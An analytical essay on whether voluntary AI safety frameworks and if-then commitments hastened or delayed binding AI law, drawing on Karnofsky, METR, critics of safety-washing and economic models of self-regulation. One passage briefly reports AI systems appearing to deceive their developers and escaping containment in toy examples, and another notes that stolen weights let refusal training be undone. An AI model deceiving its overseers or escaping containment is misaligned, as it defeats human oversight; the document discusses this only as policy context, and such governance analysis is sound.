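# Did voluntary if-then commitments advance or forestall binding AI regulation?

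## If-then commitments and the two claims about their effect on law

An if-then commitment is a promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) company that if one of its models has a given dangerous capability, the company will have given protections in place, and will delay developing or releasing the model until they are ready. Since September 2023, a dozen developers of general-purpose AI have published documents built around such commitments, generally called safety frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses the name Preparedness Framework. No law required these documents when the first companies wrote them.

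Observers of AI policy disagree about how if-then commitments affected the prospects for law. According to the stepping-stone argument, the commitments brought law sooner or improved it, because companies tried out practices that legislators could then adopt, and agreement grew around those practices. The substitution argument is that they delayed or weakened law, because a legislature has less reason to act if it believes companies are already handling a danger.

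### A worked example

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, worked through one in detail in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. His example concerns the danger that an AI model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of those want to. A model that offered the expertise to anyone would remove that limit on who could make one.

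The "if" half of the commitment specifies a tripwire, which is a capability that triggers the "then" half. Here a model crosses the tripwire when its back-and-forth advice could give a malicious novice a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In Karnofsky's notes, the novice probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and a "substantial" chance might be anything above 10 percent.

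The "then" half requires two protections. The developer may release the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting the advice. It must also keep the model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which anyone would need to run the model) where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. Secure storage matters because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

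A developer should not release, or even store, a model with the capability until it can provide both protections. In practice, this probably means pausing further development once tests show that the tripwire is near. This duty to wait separates an if-then commitment from a general pledge to take care.

Much then depends on the tests for whether a model has crossed the tripwire. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would ask novices to build and release a weapon with the model's help and compare them with a control group. Developers instead use easier substitutes, most often questions about biology and chemistry. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but the developer learns much less from a pass. Anthropic (2026) described this problem when it announced the third version of its policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests, a long laboratory trial gave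 ambiguous results, and the company had applied stricter protections as a precaution while unsure whether its models had crossed the tripwire. A legislator who wanted to turn the tripwire into a legal duty would face the same difficulty, because a court cannot easily enforce it when even the developer cannot tell whether a model has crossed it.

Real frameworks also differ from the example and from one another. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares the twelve that companies had published by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is "meaningful" help to a novice, measured against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting a release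 and eight for halting development, so not every framework includes a duty to wait.

### From the first frameworks to the Seoul commitments

The idea became public in September 2023, when METR, then called ARC Evals, posted *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* and Anthropic published the first framework. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. In May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. During 2025 California, New York and the European Union adopted rules that made safety frameworks part of a developer's legal obligations or a way of meeting them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

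The Seoul promises, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, extended the idea beyond the three companies that started it. The British and South Korean governments secured them from companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The policy database AGORA reproduces the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable" without mitigation and to explain how it would stay below them. If mitigations cannot keep a risk below the threshold, the companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and may change its approach if it publicly explains why. There is no penalty for breaking the commitments.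 At the end of 2025, METR's list of published frameworks included ten of the sixteen original signatories. The other six were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute.

Reactions on the day of the announcement already differed on how the commitments related to law. The summit's press release, the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thought the commitments would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, expected them to help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Among the company representatives in the release, only Hendrycks and IBM's privacy chief mentioned regulation; the others talked about best practices, norms and standards. A press release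 is weak evidence of intentions, but their silence on regulation is compatible with both the argument that the commitments advanced binding rules and the argument that they forestalled them.

### What "advancing" a law could mean

Binding regulation is a legal duty that a public authority or court can enforce against a developer. The Seoul commitments are not law, even though two governments announced them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary. But developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet the binding obligations of the EU's AI Act, while those that do not sign have to show equivalent compliance some other way (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). A legislature can also require companies to write a framework and comply with it, as California did in Senate Bill 53 (SB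 53). The companies' promises then become enforceable, although the companies still decide much of what they promise.

Voluntary commitments could change when a binding AI law arrives, how strict it is, and what form it takes. The form is the kind of duty the law imposes, such as publishing a plan, obtaining a licence before training a model, or paying damages after a harm, and any of these can be strict or lax. Commitments could bring a law sooner but make it weaker. Suppose that without commitments, a legislature would have passed a licensing law in 2029, after a serious accident. With them, it instead passes a law in 2025 that only requires companies to publish and follow their own frameworks. Whether the commitments advanced regulation in this invented case depends on how much protection the early law gives in the meantime, and on whether it makes the stricter law easier or harder to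 pass later.

According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay in the newsletter Model Republic, passing any law in California, New York or Brussels required working with the industry's existing approach instead of replacing it. If so, the frameworks made the laws possible but also limited what they could require. Early advocates had hoped for more. METR expected outsiders to seek higher safety standards than developers had set for themselves, and Karnofsky wrote that developers should eventually face stricter rules than they would choose. A law that only copies the frameworks would therefore achieve only part of what these advocates wanted.

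Critics often combine the substitution argument with a separate charge of safety-washing. *Beware safety-washing*, an essay that models the word on "greenwashing", defines it as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a high priority for a company. "Ethics washing" is an older, related charge. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes a warning by the scholar Wagner that companies were turning to ethics as the "easy" or "soft" option to avoid regulation, though the same passage allows that self-regulatory principles could inspire lawmakers. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) raises a similar concern about protective technologies, which it argues can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that industry controls.

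Safety-washing is a claim about whether a commitment is honest and substantive, whereas substitution is a claim about its political effect. A sincere and effective commitment could still reduce the demand for law, perhaps more than an empty one would, because it would leave less visible harm to legislate about. An empty commitment could provoke a law once the public noticed. Proof that a company broke its word therefore does not show that its promise delayed regulation. Forestalling, which means heading off a law through voluntary action, also differs from federal preemption, in which a national law or policy overrides state laws.

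### Four hypotheses

There are two other possibilities besides the stepping-stone and substitution arguments. Public pressure may have produced both the commitments and the laws, with neither causing the other, or the commitments may have had no effect on law. Each hypothesis predicts different observations.

| Hypothesis | How promises relate to law | What one would expect to observe |
|---|---|---|
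| Stepping stone | Companies test practices and build agreement; legislators write the results into law | Laws borrow concepts from the frameworks; lawmakers cite experience with them; developers accept duties they already carry out; later laws ask for more |
| Substitute | Promises reduce the demand for law | Opponents of bills point to the promises; people who learn of the promises support regulation less; companies promise more when a bill looms and less when the threat fades; laws stop at existing practice |
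| Common cause | Public pressure produces both | Promises and bills increase together after incidents or warnings; bills also appear where developers have promised nothing; the association weakens among places under equal pressure |
| No effect | No causal link in either direction | Laws follow elections, party control and lobbying; drafters take their provisions from other sources; lawmakers act alike whether or not they know of the promises |

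Some of these observations do little to distinguish the two hypotheses. The most visible is that the 2025 rules in California, New York and Europe all use safety frameworks. Williams and Freund call the companies' documents a foundation for these rules, and Zhang and colleagues see an "emerging global convergence" around them. The stepping-stone hypothesis predicts such borrowing, but the substitution hypothesis predicts laws that require no more than companies already do, and a law that borrows heavily may fit that description too. The borrowing is good evidence that commitments affected the form of law, so it is hard to argue that they had no effect at all, but it leaves open whether they affected the law's timing or strictness.

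It is also hard to infer the commitments' effect on law from the order of events. By the end of October 2023, METR's original page already cited a California state senator's press release and a speech by the British technology secretary as discussions of responsible scaling. Politicians and companies had taken up the idea within weeks of each other, as we would expect if both were responding to the same cause. Companies may also have made promises because they expected laws.

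Governments asked for the Seoul commitments, which also makes their effect on law harder to judge. A government that does not want to legislate may seek promises from companies instead. The result would be many promises and little law, as the substitution hypothesis predicts, but the cause would be the government's existing reluctance to legislate, not the promises.

One hypothesis can also hold in some places while the other holds elsewhere. Anthropic says the principles behind the frameworks helped inform policy in California, New York and the EU, but that government action on AI safety "has moved slowly" and safety discussions have gained no real traction at the US federal level. The company has an interest in making its policy look influential, so its admission of slow progress deserves somewhat more weight than its claim of influence.

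### The law that nobody can observe

The effect of the commitments is the difference between the law that exists and the law that would exist without them. Only the existing law can be observed. Medical researchers deal with the same problem by giving a drug to some patients and withholding it from others. No comparable control group exists here, because most of the leading developers adopted frameworks within about two years and the documents were public, so legislators everywhere could read them. Too few legislatures have passed laws on frontier AI for statistics to make up for the lack of a control group.

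China offers a partial comparison. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, which Zhang and colleagues describe, date from August 2023, a month before the first safety framework. They require providers of certain public-facing models to register them and pass a security assessment before release. Binding AI law can therefore arrive without earlier if-then commitments. But Chinese regulation has so far aimed mainly at content and security, and less at catastrophic risk, and China's political system is too different for its example to show how California or Europe would have regulated AI without frameworks.

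The remaining evidence is indirect. Statements by the people who designed the commitments show what they were trying to do, which matters for the charge of bad faith but not much for the outcome. Formal models can show when a company gains by promising just enough to head off a law. They establish that such substitution is possible, but not that it happened. Survey experiments come closest to providing a real control group, since researchers can tell a random half of their subjects about a voluntary commitment and then ask everyone about regulation. But the subjects are members of the public, and their answers may not predict how legislators vote.

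Older industries provide completed cases, some spanning decades, though their technologies and politics differ from those of AI. They can also test an assumption behind the stepping-stone argument. Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, argues that showing a practice works voluntarily is crucial to eventually writing it into law. If other industries acquired strict laws without such a trial period, the trial is at most useful, not necessary.

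For AI itself, a defeated bill can help show who used the commitments as an argument and whether the person who made the final decision relied on it. Enacted laws show what legislators borrowed from the commitments and where they went further. Companies' positions on national legislation show whether they accept as a legal duty what they have already promised. Their conduct over time is also evidence about substitution, because that hypothesis predicts weaker promises once the threat of law recedes. This last kind of evidence is still scarce. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found few outside assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks, partly because most frameworks are recent and no standardised external audits exist.

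## What the authors of the commitments promised and what critics charged

Nearly all the people who designed if-then commitments thought regulation would be necessary, though they were writing before anyone knew what legislators would do. Critics writing in the same months expected the commitments to hinder regulation.

### Karnofsky's case for practising first

Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer, published in September 2024, is the fullest statement of the stepping-stone argument. It starts from his view that the best models of the day could not yet cause a catastrophe, and that nobody could say when later ones might. But some protections take a long time to build, so a developer that waits for the danger to appear may not have them ready in time.

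Karnofsky considered conditional promises an appealing compromise because people who disagree about how soon a dangerous capability will arrive can support the same plan. Someone who expects it next year will expect strict protections then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive will expect the company to pay for some testing and little else.

He also thought nobody yet knew how to write good rules. There had been little discussion of such ideas before late 2023, and basic questions were unsettled, including how to tell whether a model has a dangerous capability and whether a protection is sufficient. He described the work as "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that many current tests might look ill-conceived in a year or two. He thought voluntary policies, and public criticism of them, might be the fastest way to learn, and that the policies could also build agreement around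 a possible framework for regulation.

Karnofsky did not expect voluntary policies to be enough. He wrote that, in the long run, promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. Dangerous capabilities would also become cheaper to produce, which would bring in developers that had made no commitments. The commitments would therefore need support from regulation stricter than developers would choose for themselves, and probably from international coordination.

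In the primer's example timeline, more companies, governments and civil society groups would publish if-then commitments over one to two years, while the companies that already had them found out which procedures worked. Attention would then turn to formal industry standards and outside audits. Once the practices were mature enough for formal standards, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now", policymakers could base regulations on them. That would have been around autumn 2026, somewhat later than the first actual laws on safety frameworks. In the meantime, Karnofsky wanted policymakers to ask companies about their tripwires in hearings and letters. He also suggested regulatory incentives for companies to write commitments, but thought it was probably too early to make them follow specific ones.

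This argument gives more reason to think that practice would improve a law than that it would make one more likely. If companies discover that a test is useless, legislators can avoid requiring it. But the last step of the timeline only puts policymakers "in a position to" regulate. They would still have to want to regulate, and to overcome objections from companies facing stricter rules than the ones they had set themselves. Karnofsky gives little reason to expect this beyond the hope of consensus.

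### Other versions of the argument

METR had made a similar case a year earlier for what it called "responsible scaling policies", where "scaling" means making AI systems more capable, typically by training larger ones. It hoped more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outsiders would compare and criticise the policies, and developers would work out the practical details by following them. Regulators could then draw on tested practices and hire the people who had carried them out. METR envisaged audits, state and national regulation and, in time, treaties or conditional sanctions.

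METR also wrote that it did not intend these policies "as a substitute for regulation, now or in the future". According to a note, it edited this paragraph on 26 October 2023, a month after publication, because some readers had worried that METR would seem to be recommending the policies in place of regulation or an immediate global pause. The risk of substitution was therefore part of the discussion almost from the start.

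METR credits Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, with much of the thinking behind the idea. Christiano explicitly said he believed that developers made effective regulation more likely by adopting these policies, a claim that Karnofsky's primer mostly leaves implicit. He said he would have had significant reservations if he had believed the opposite. He thought the policies would inform lawmakers about existing practice and lend legitimacy to the idea that safe development can require serious precautions. He added that he was not a policy expert and that his impression came partly from talking to people who knew more about policy.

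Christiano had mostly recommended voluntary policies in situations where he thought the likely alternative was less action. A published policy is probably an improvement if the company would otherwise do nothing. But when a legislature is close to passing a strict bill, the same policy might give wavering members a reason to vote no, and Christiano's experience provides little evidence about that case.

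An Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy described in more detail how such commitments could lead to regulation. Companies would promise to stop at certain capabilities, and they would accept strict conditions because these applied only to future models. Governments would see the system working and turn it into binding regulation. The researcher argued that governments are good at dealing with an industry in which most companies have accepted a standard and a few are ignoring it, because the remedy is obvious. The researcher also thought that campaigners for a pause should demand mandatory policies of this kind, ideally stronger than the companies' own, because a government could not tell from the word "pause" alone what to enact.

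In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) gave the commitments a smaller role. They wanted governments to build strong regulatory institutions immediately. Meanwhile, companies should make detailed if-then commitments, open to independent scrutiny, to "bridge the time until regulations are complete". Regulators would draw on the best of these, among other inputs, when setting standards for every company.

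The paper also proposes writing the if-then structure into law. Strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities, and would relax if progress was slow. Governments should be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems. Developers would have to show that their plans kept risks within acceptable limits, as companies in aviation and medical devices already do.

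Karnofsky and Bengio and colleagues both regarded commitments as a step towards law, but they disagreed about the order. Karnofsky wanted experience with commitments before governments prescribed specific ones. In the *Science* paper, governments write the rules without waiting for that experience, and commitments apply until the rules are in place. If the commitments turn out badly, Karnofsky's view could justify more practice before legislating, while the *Science* paper's "bridge" view would be a reason to legislate sooner.

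### The designers' ties and motives

Many of the people making these arguments had ties to AI developers. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. He joined Anthropic in January 2025. The *Science* paper reports that Jeff Clune was an adviser to Google DeepMind, that Anca Dragan joined the company after the manuscript was written, and that others had founded AI companies.

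These ties are a reason to ask whether the designers preferred promises to law. Their calls for strict regulation are some evidence that they did not, though it is easy to support regulation in general when no particular bill is at stake. I put more weight on Karnofsky's published views, because someone trying to keep governments out of AI would be unlikely to go so far beyond anything the companies were offering. He wrote in *We're Not Ready* that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on making general AI systems more capable and on building more of the hardware used to train them. He also thought, though with very low confidence, that a US moratorium on training runs above the then-current scale would probably be good.

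Anthropic's motives as a company are harder to determine. In 2026, it wrote that it had hoped such policies would become voluntary industry standards "or go on to inform AI laws". It seems to have regarded either outcome as a success, which fits both the stepping-stone and the substitution arguments. Anthropic wrote this after several of the laws had passed, so it is weaker evidence of the company's intentions in 2023 than a statement from that time would be.

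Commitments made in good faith could still forestall regulation. A lobbyist can use a sincere proposal to argue against a bill, and a legislator may hear that companies have safety policies without hearing that the people who wrote them also wanted regulation.

### The charge that the promises are empty

When the debate began, critics had only Anthropic's framework to examine, and they thought it was vaguest about the most dangerous models. Anthropic had set out detailed safeguards for its third safety level, which covered models that might help people cause a catastrophe, but had left most of the fourth level for later. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a dialogue from late 2023, both speakers call this an IOU on the most important questions. One thought it was probably acceptable. The other thought the policy had little force and expected the same of other companies'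 policies. He or she reasoned that a binding document makes it hard to change course, so a company will avoid binding itself to anything that matters.

The two speakers roughly agreed that there was about a 60 percent chance of Anthropic writing tests and some specific safeguards for the fourth level within two years, provided its models had not reached the third by then. The sceptic worried about the other 40 percent. In that case, the policy would have relieved the pressure on Anthropic and won it the support of leading safety advocates, but Anthropic would never have written the tests and safeguards it promised.

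A specialist in AI standards objected that Anthropic's policy called some dangers "unlikely", which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. If something "unlikely" happens, nobody can tell whether the company managed the risk badly or had bad luck. In other dangerous industries, risk management begins with a statement of how much risk is acceptable, in both likelihood and severity. American nuclear regulators, for instance, require reactor designs to meet a theoretical limit of one damaged core in 10,000 years. The specialist proposed that independent forecasters and risk experts estimate risks such as the yearly chance that a particular country steals a model's weights, and publish their methods and results.

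Defenders conceded much of this. METR warned that the science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught the early signs without constant false alarms. The defenders' main reply was that even a weak policy gives outsiders something specific to criticize. The more favourable speaker in the dialogue wanted every leading developer to publish a policy, even a "wildly unsafe" one, because people could then argue about its quality. A written policy would also make it easier for employees to object or blow the whistle when the company didn't follow it.

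The defenders also expected the policies to reduce risk directly. Christiano thought very good policies might cut it tenfold, and the favourable speaker in the dialogue thought fivefold was more plausible. Both figures are guesses about policies better than those that existed, so they do not rebut a complaint about Anthropic's actual text.

The Anthropic researcher who had helped draft that text answered the standards specialist differently. The researcher wrote that everyone agreed the current policies were insufficient, and that the disagreement was over whether adopting them made better regulation easier to pass later. I think this is right as far as law is concerned. A weak policy may even help the case for a bill if legislators recognise that it is weak, but the danger is that they will mistake it for a strong one.

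### The charge that the promises reassure policymakers

Leahy and Gabe reported that this was already happening in October 2023. They were campaigning for a halt to progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) and had been meeting politicians, investors and others. They wrote that people in these meetings had repeatedly told them that they were in the minority and that most of the AI safety community thought there was an acceptable way to continue. They blamed safety researchers who privately wanted a halt but publicly praised responsible scaling policies. They also wrote that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used the company's policy to portray a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. They concluded that Christiano's idea was "being used to safety-wash scaling".

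The mechanism they describe is plausible. A policymaker could lose interest in a halt, even without believing that AI is safe, if respected experts seem to favour something milder. Leahy and Gabe were also describing their own meetings, so their post comes closest among these early texts to evidence of an actual effect. But they do not name a politician who changed position or a measure that failed as a result, and they had a stake in the outcome.

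One reader of the post pointed out that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 if that seems achievable. Another asked whether most people at AI safety organisations believed that all progress should stop, since those who did not were hiding nothing. The harm Leahy and Gabe describe also covers only part of the substitution argument, because it concerns a halt, which is one possible measure and a much stricter one than most legislatures were considering. Safety frameworks could have made a moratorium seem extreme while making a law on testing or disclosure seem reasonable.

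Much of the dispute was about the name. The sceptic in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* complained that "responsible scaling" assumes companies can scale responsibly and should normally keep going, and that policymakers would mostly hear "these people say they are being responsible". The sceptic preferred "Conditional Pause Commitments", under which companies would simply state when they would stop and when they would resume. The other speaker thought this term was better, but noted that it left out the protections that determine whether a pause is needed.

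The standards specialist suggested calling the policies "voluntary safety commitments" and stating prominently that they were not suitable as public policy. The specialist feared that without such a statement, companies would promote a lax version and officials would accept it, because nobody had quantified the details that separated a lax policy from an ambitious one. Christiano granted that the existing name might be wrong, since it could give a false sense of security. By then it had already spread. "Responsible Capability Scaling" appeared in the programme of the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, according to the notes to the Carnegie Endowment primer. The primer itself mostly uses "if-then commitments", which does not imply that anyone is being responsible.

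In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky acknowledged that governments might refrain from regulating because of the policies, or might write them into law and do nothing more ambitious. If there was strong political support for rules that went well beyond what companies wanted, he expected lawmakers to treat the industry's own practice as a minimum. If there was not, he thought strict rules would fail anyway, and having conditional pauses in industry standards would be a major benefit. He concluded that the risk was relatively low and worth taking.

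This reasoning assumes that companies' promises do not affect political support. Under the substitution argument, they do. If promises make voters and legislators less worried, they could turn Karnofsky's first situation into his second, and a law that would have passed will fail. He gave no evidence that this would not happen, and the critics gave little evidence that it would. The passage shows that the designers knew in 2023 that their proposal might displace regulation, and went ahead because they thought it unlikely.

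### The charge that "too early" has no end date

Karnofsky thought the practices needed to mature before anyone prescribed specific commitments, but he gave no test for when they would be mature enough. An if-then commitment specifies the observation that should make a company act, whereas legislators had no comparable signal for when to stop waiting. A company that does not want a law can always point to some unsolved problem in testing AI models as a reason to wait.

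The standards specialist doubted that voluntary practices would improve quickly enough to justify the wait, and asked for an example of any industry where they had done so within five years. Aviation had become much safer, but only over decades and after many crashes. The Anthropic researcher replied that there would be plenty of chances to revise early rules, because interest in regulating AI would keep growing along with its economic impact. They disagreed partly about how fast AI would progress. If dangerous capabilities were only a few years away, there might be time to pass one law but not to revise it. Karnofsky himself cautioned that, in that case, nobody should assume the commitments would be developed enough to contain the risks.

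In autumn 2024, Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, criticized the sudden popularity of calls for "evidence-based policy", which often came from critics of California's SB 1047. It argued that the clearest evidence that AI can cause a catastrophe would be a catastrophe, which policy is meant to prevent, so anyone sincere about evidence should say in advance which findings would justify action. Those who refused, it suggested, might be interested "merely in forestalling any regulation at all". The newsletter recommended if-then commitments because they specify the evidence beforehand.

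The newsletter also said a government could leave the commitments voluntary, require companies to write their own and keep to them, or write the commitments itself. Transformer thought it premature to put particular commitments into law, because too little was known about which capabilities were dangerous and how to test for them. But it favoured requiring companies to have their own, because competitive pressure would lead them to ignore unenforced promises, and because a law might take another 24 months if legislators waited for a model to cross a tripwire.

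Karnofsky's caution is compatible with this position. He advised against prescribing "specific if-then commitments", but in the same sentence allowed for regulatory incentives to develop them. Quoting his "too early" against a law that merely requires companies to have a framework would go beyond what he wrote.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* raises the further problem that tripwires can move. It suggests that people in 2020 would have called for a pause if an AI system appeared to deceive its developers, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act as an agent. Models had since done all of these things or come close, so the post concludes that companies should pause now. The exercise is somewhat unfair, because nobody made these commitments in 2020 and it is easy to choose old tripwires in hindsight. Still, a company that writes its tripwires late has an incentive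 to set them beyond what its models can already do. Defenders could reply that some early tripwires should be dropped as people learn which capabilities are dangerous. That is often true, but outsiders can't tell whether a company dropped a tripwire because it learned something or because the limit was inconvenient.

The automatic triggers that Bengio and colleagues proposed would remove the need to choose a date. A legislature could pass the whole law now, with its strictest parts taking effect only when models reached a given capability. Somebody would still have to decide whether a model had reached it. Anthropic had hoped that its own thresholds would work similarly without a law. When a model crossed one, the company would take the evidence to governments and ask them to act. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had only "a weak external case" for asking anyone else to act because its test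 results were ambiguous.

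## Models of firms that regulate themselves under threat of law

Neither Karnofsky nor his critics worked out when a company would gain by volunteering precautions to avoid a law. Economists have studied that question since at least the 1990s, mostly with polluting factories in mind. In some of their models voluntary action prevents a law, and in others it leads to one.

### Volunteering just enough

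Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the fact that getting a law passed takes effort. People who want less pollution have to learn what it does to them, find one another, agree on a demand and lobby for it. If factories clean up somewhat on their own, these people have less to gain from a law, and at some point they will not bother. The factories can then avoid a strict law by doing less than it would have required.

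Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law would require 10 units of precaution, each worth 2 to the public, and that winning the law would cost the public 8 in time and money. The law would be worth 20, leaving the public 12 ahead. Now suppose the companies volunteer 6 units, worth 12, before anyone campaigns. A law would then add only 4 units, worth 8, which is what the campaign would cost. The public would gain nothing by campaigning, so the companies provide 6 units instead of 10.

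The companies have to volunteer more when the campaign costs less. If it cost 4, they would need to volunteer 8 units, and if it cost 14, 3 units would be enough. At 20 or more, nobody would campaign even if the companies did nothing, so they would have no reason to volunteer. In general, if a law requires *L* units worth *b* each and costs *c* to win, the companies must volunteer at least *L* − *c*/*b*.

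The published model is similar but has more steps. Firms first choose how much to clean up. Consumers see this and decide whether to pay the cost of organising. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. As in the example, firms volunteer less as organising becomes more expensive. But when organising is very cheap, cleaning up enough to prevent a campaign may cost firms more than fighting one, so they may volunteer nothing and accept the risk of legislation.

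Maxwell and colleagues also compared American states between 1987 and 1992, and found that releases of 17 toxic chemicals, relative to industrial output, were lower where more people belonged to conservation groups. This supports the claim that firms regulate themselves more when a law seems more likely, but it does not show that their efforts stopped a law from passing.

Consumers in this model can gain when firms forestall a law. In the invented example they only break even, because the law always requires 10 units. In the model, if firms have already taken some precautions voluntarily, the government would require less on top of that. But the reduction is smaller than the amount firms have volunteered, so total precaution would be higher, and consumers would spend less on lobbying for it. To keep consumers from lobbying, firms have to leave them as well off as they would be under that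 better outcome. The result holds only if neither side's lobbying has much effect on how well the other side's works. Where it does hold, the absence of a law is not in itself evidence that the public lost anything.

All of this assumes that voluntary effort is binding. Maxwell and colleagues have in mind, for example, a cleaner production process, or a contract that gives an environmental group the right to dictate how a firm operates. The public may discount a promise that a company can withdraw. If the public in the example expects companies to keep their promises only half the time, it will count 6 promised units as 3. The companies would then have to promise 12 units to stop the campaign. A company that meant to keep its word would rather accept the law, which requires only 10, at least if we ignore what it would spend on fighting the law. On the same assumption, honest companies in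 this example can forestall the law only if the public expects to receive at least 60 percent of what they promise.

The public can also be too trusting. If it believes it is getting 6 units but actually gets 2, it does not campaign and ends up with 4 instead of the 12 it would have had from the law. In this safety-washing case, the public loses 8 because it believed the promise. It would lose just as much if the company were sincere but its precautions did not work. When companies deliver the 6 units, their promises displace the law just as completely, but the public loses nothing.

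### Delay and deadlock

In the forestalling model, a law either passes or does not. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, add time and activists who can organise boycotts. They find that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. The regulator has a reason to wait because it avoids the expense of making and enforcing a rule if the firm acts first. The firm also has a reason to wait, since the regulator may never act, and the harm continues while both hold off. If this happens with AI, voluntary commitments could postpone a law even if nobody lobbied against it or acted in bad faith.

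In Egorov and Harstad's model, who gains from self-regulation depends on whether a regulator is active. Without an active regulator, firms regulate themselves to prevent or end boycotts, and the combination of activism and self-regulation helps activists and hurts firms. When a regulator is active, firms regulate themselves to forestall public rules, and the combination helps firms and hurts activists. This resembles Christiano's view that voluntary policies made most sense where the likely alternative was less action.

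Firms may be able to avoid a new law by satisfying a few legislators, even if the public remains unsatisfied. *Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics* (Baron 2014) uses the gridlock interval, which is the range of existing policies that a legislature cannot change because any proposal would lose a vote it needs. If a bill needs sixty votes out of a hundred, a firm only has to do enough that the sixtieth member no longer prefers the bill to the status quo. In Baron's model, the firm regulates itself exactly to the edge of this range, unless a threatened activist campaign pushes it further.

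Baron also treats self-regulation and lobbying as substitutes. When activists make an issue more prominent among the constituents of the legislators whose votes decide the outcome, lobbying becomes more expensive, so the firm lobbies less and regulates itself more. Applied to AI, the model suggests that developers would need to promise less when the legislature is deeply divided than when a majority could easily pass a bill. If a divided legislature passed few AI laws, that would then be due more to the division than to the developers' promises.

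*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) gives another reason for caution about cause and effect. Earlier work treated agreements between governments and polluters as a low-cost way to forestall inefficient rules. In Lyon's more general model, a government may use these weak agreements because political opposition has already made an environmental tax impossible. The Seoul commitments could have arisen in a similar way.

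### Voluntary action that invites a law

Legislators often do not know what a precaution will cost. A company that takes the precaution voluntarily gives them some evidence that it is affordable. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, asks when a company would want to provide this evidence, given that a stricter law may follow.

The model has two competing firms and a government that wants to do what is best for society. A clean technology is available, and one firm can use it more cheaply than the other. Both firms know whether the technology is cheap or expensive overall. The government does not, and its initial estimate of the cost is too high for it to require the technology. In the first period, the more efficient firm may adopt the technology anyway. The government sees the firm's choice, revises its estimate, and decides whether to make the technology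 compulsory in the second period.

The efficient firm gains from the law only if it raises the rival's costs by sufficiently more than its own, which means more than twice as much when the two firms compete by choosing how much to produce. In Denicolò's numerical example of such competition, the law raises the efficient firm's profit by about 56 percent if the technology is cheap and about 27 percent if it is expensive, while the rival loses most of its profit either way. Announcing that the technology is cheap would therefore persuade nobody, since the efficient firm wants the law in both cases. Adopting the technology is more convincing because, if it were expensive, the firm would lose about 44 percent of its profit while it was the only one using it.

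Even so, a firm may bluff. In the same example, bluffing is profitable if the period after the law matters more than 1.65 times as much to the firm as the period before. The government may then make the technology compulsory even though it costs society more than it is worth. Denicolò accepts that these results require restrictive conditions: the leader must profit from the law, the law must be worthwhile only if costs are low, the government must start out doubtful, and the firm must care enough about future profits.

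Publishing an AI safety framework costs little, and most of what an if-then commitment requires applies only when a model approaches a tripwire. A legislator can therefore learn more about whether precautions are affordable from a developer that has paid for secure storage of its model weights, or held back a profitable release, than from one that has only promised to. If commitments advanced regulation by showing that precautions were practical, they probably did so mainly where companies had already taken those precautions.

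A leader may also want a law because it binds competitors. Innes and Sam (2008) list this motive, along with forestalling regulation, as a possible reason for firms to cut pollution voluntarily, and trace the idea of raising rivals' costs to Salop and Scheffman (1983). The leader already pays for the precaution, so a rule that makes everyone pay removes the leader's disadvantage. This motive could produce a law sooner, but probably one modelled on the leader's practice. Such a law might burden smaller competitors without requiring anything new of the leader.

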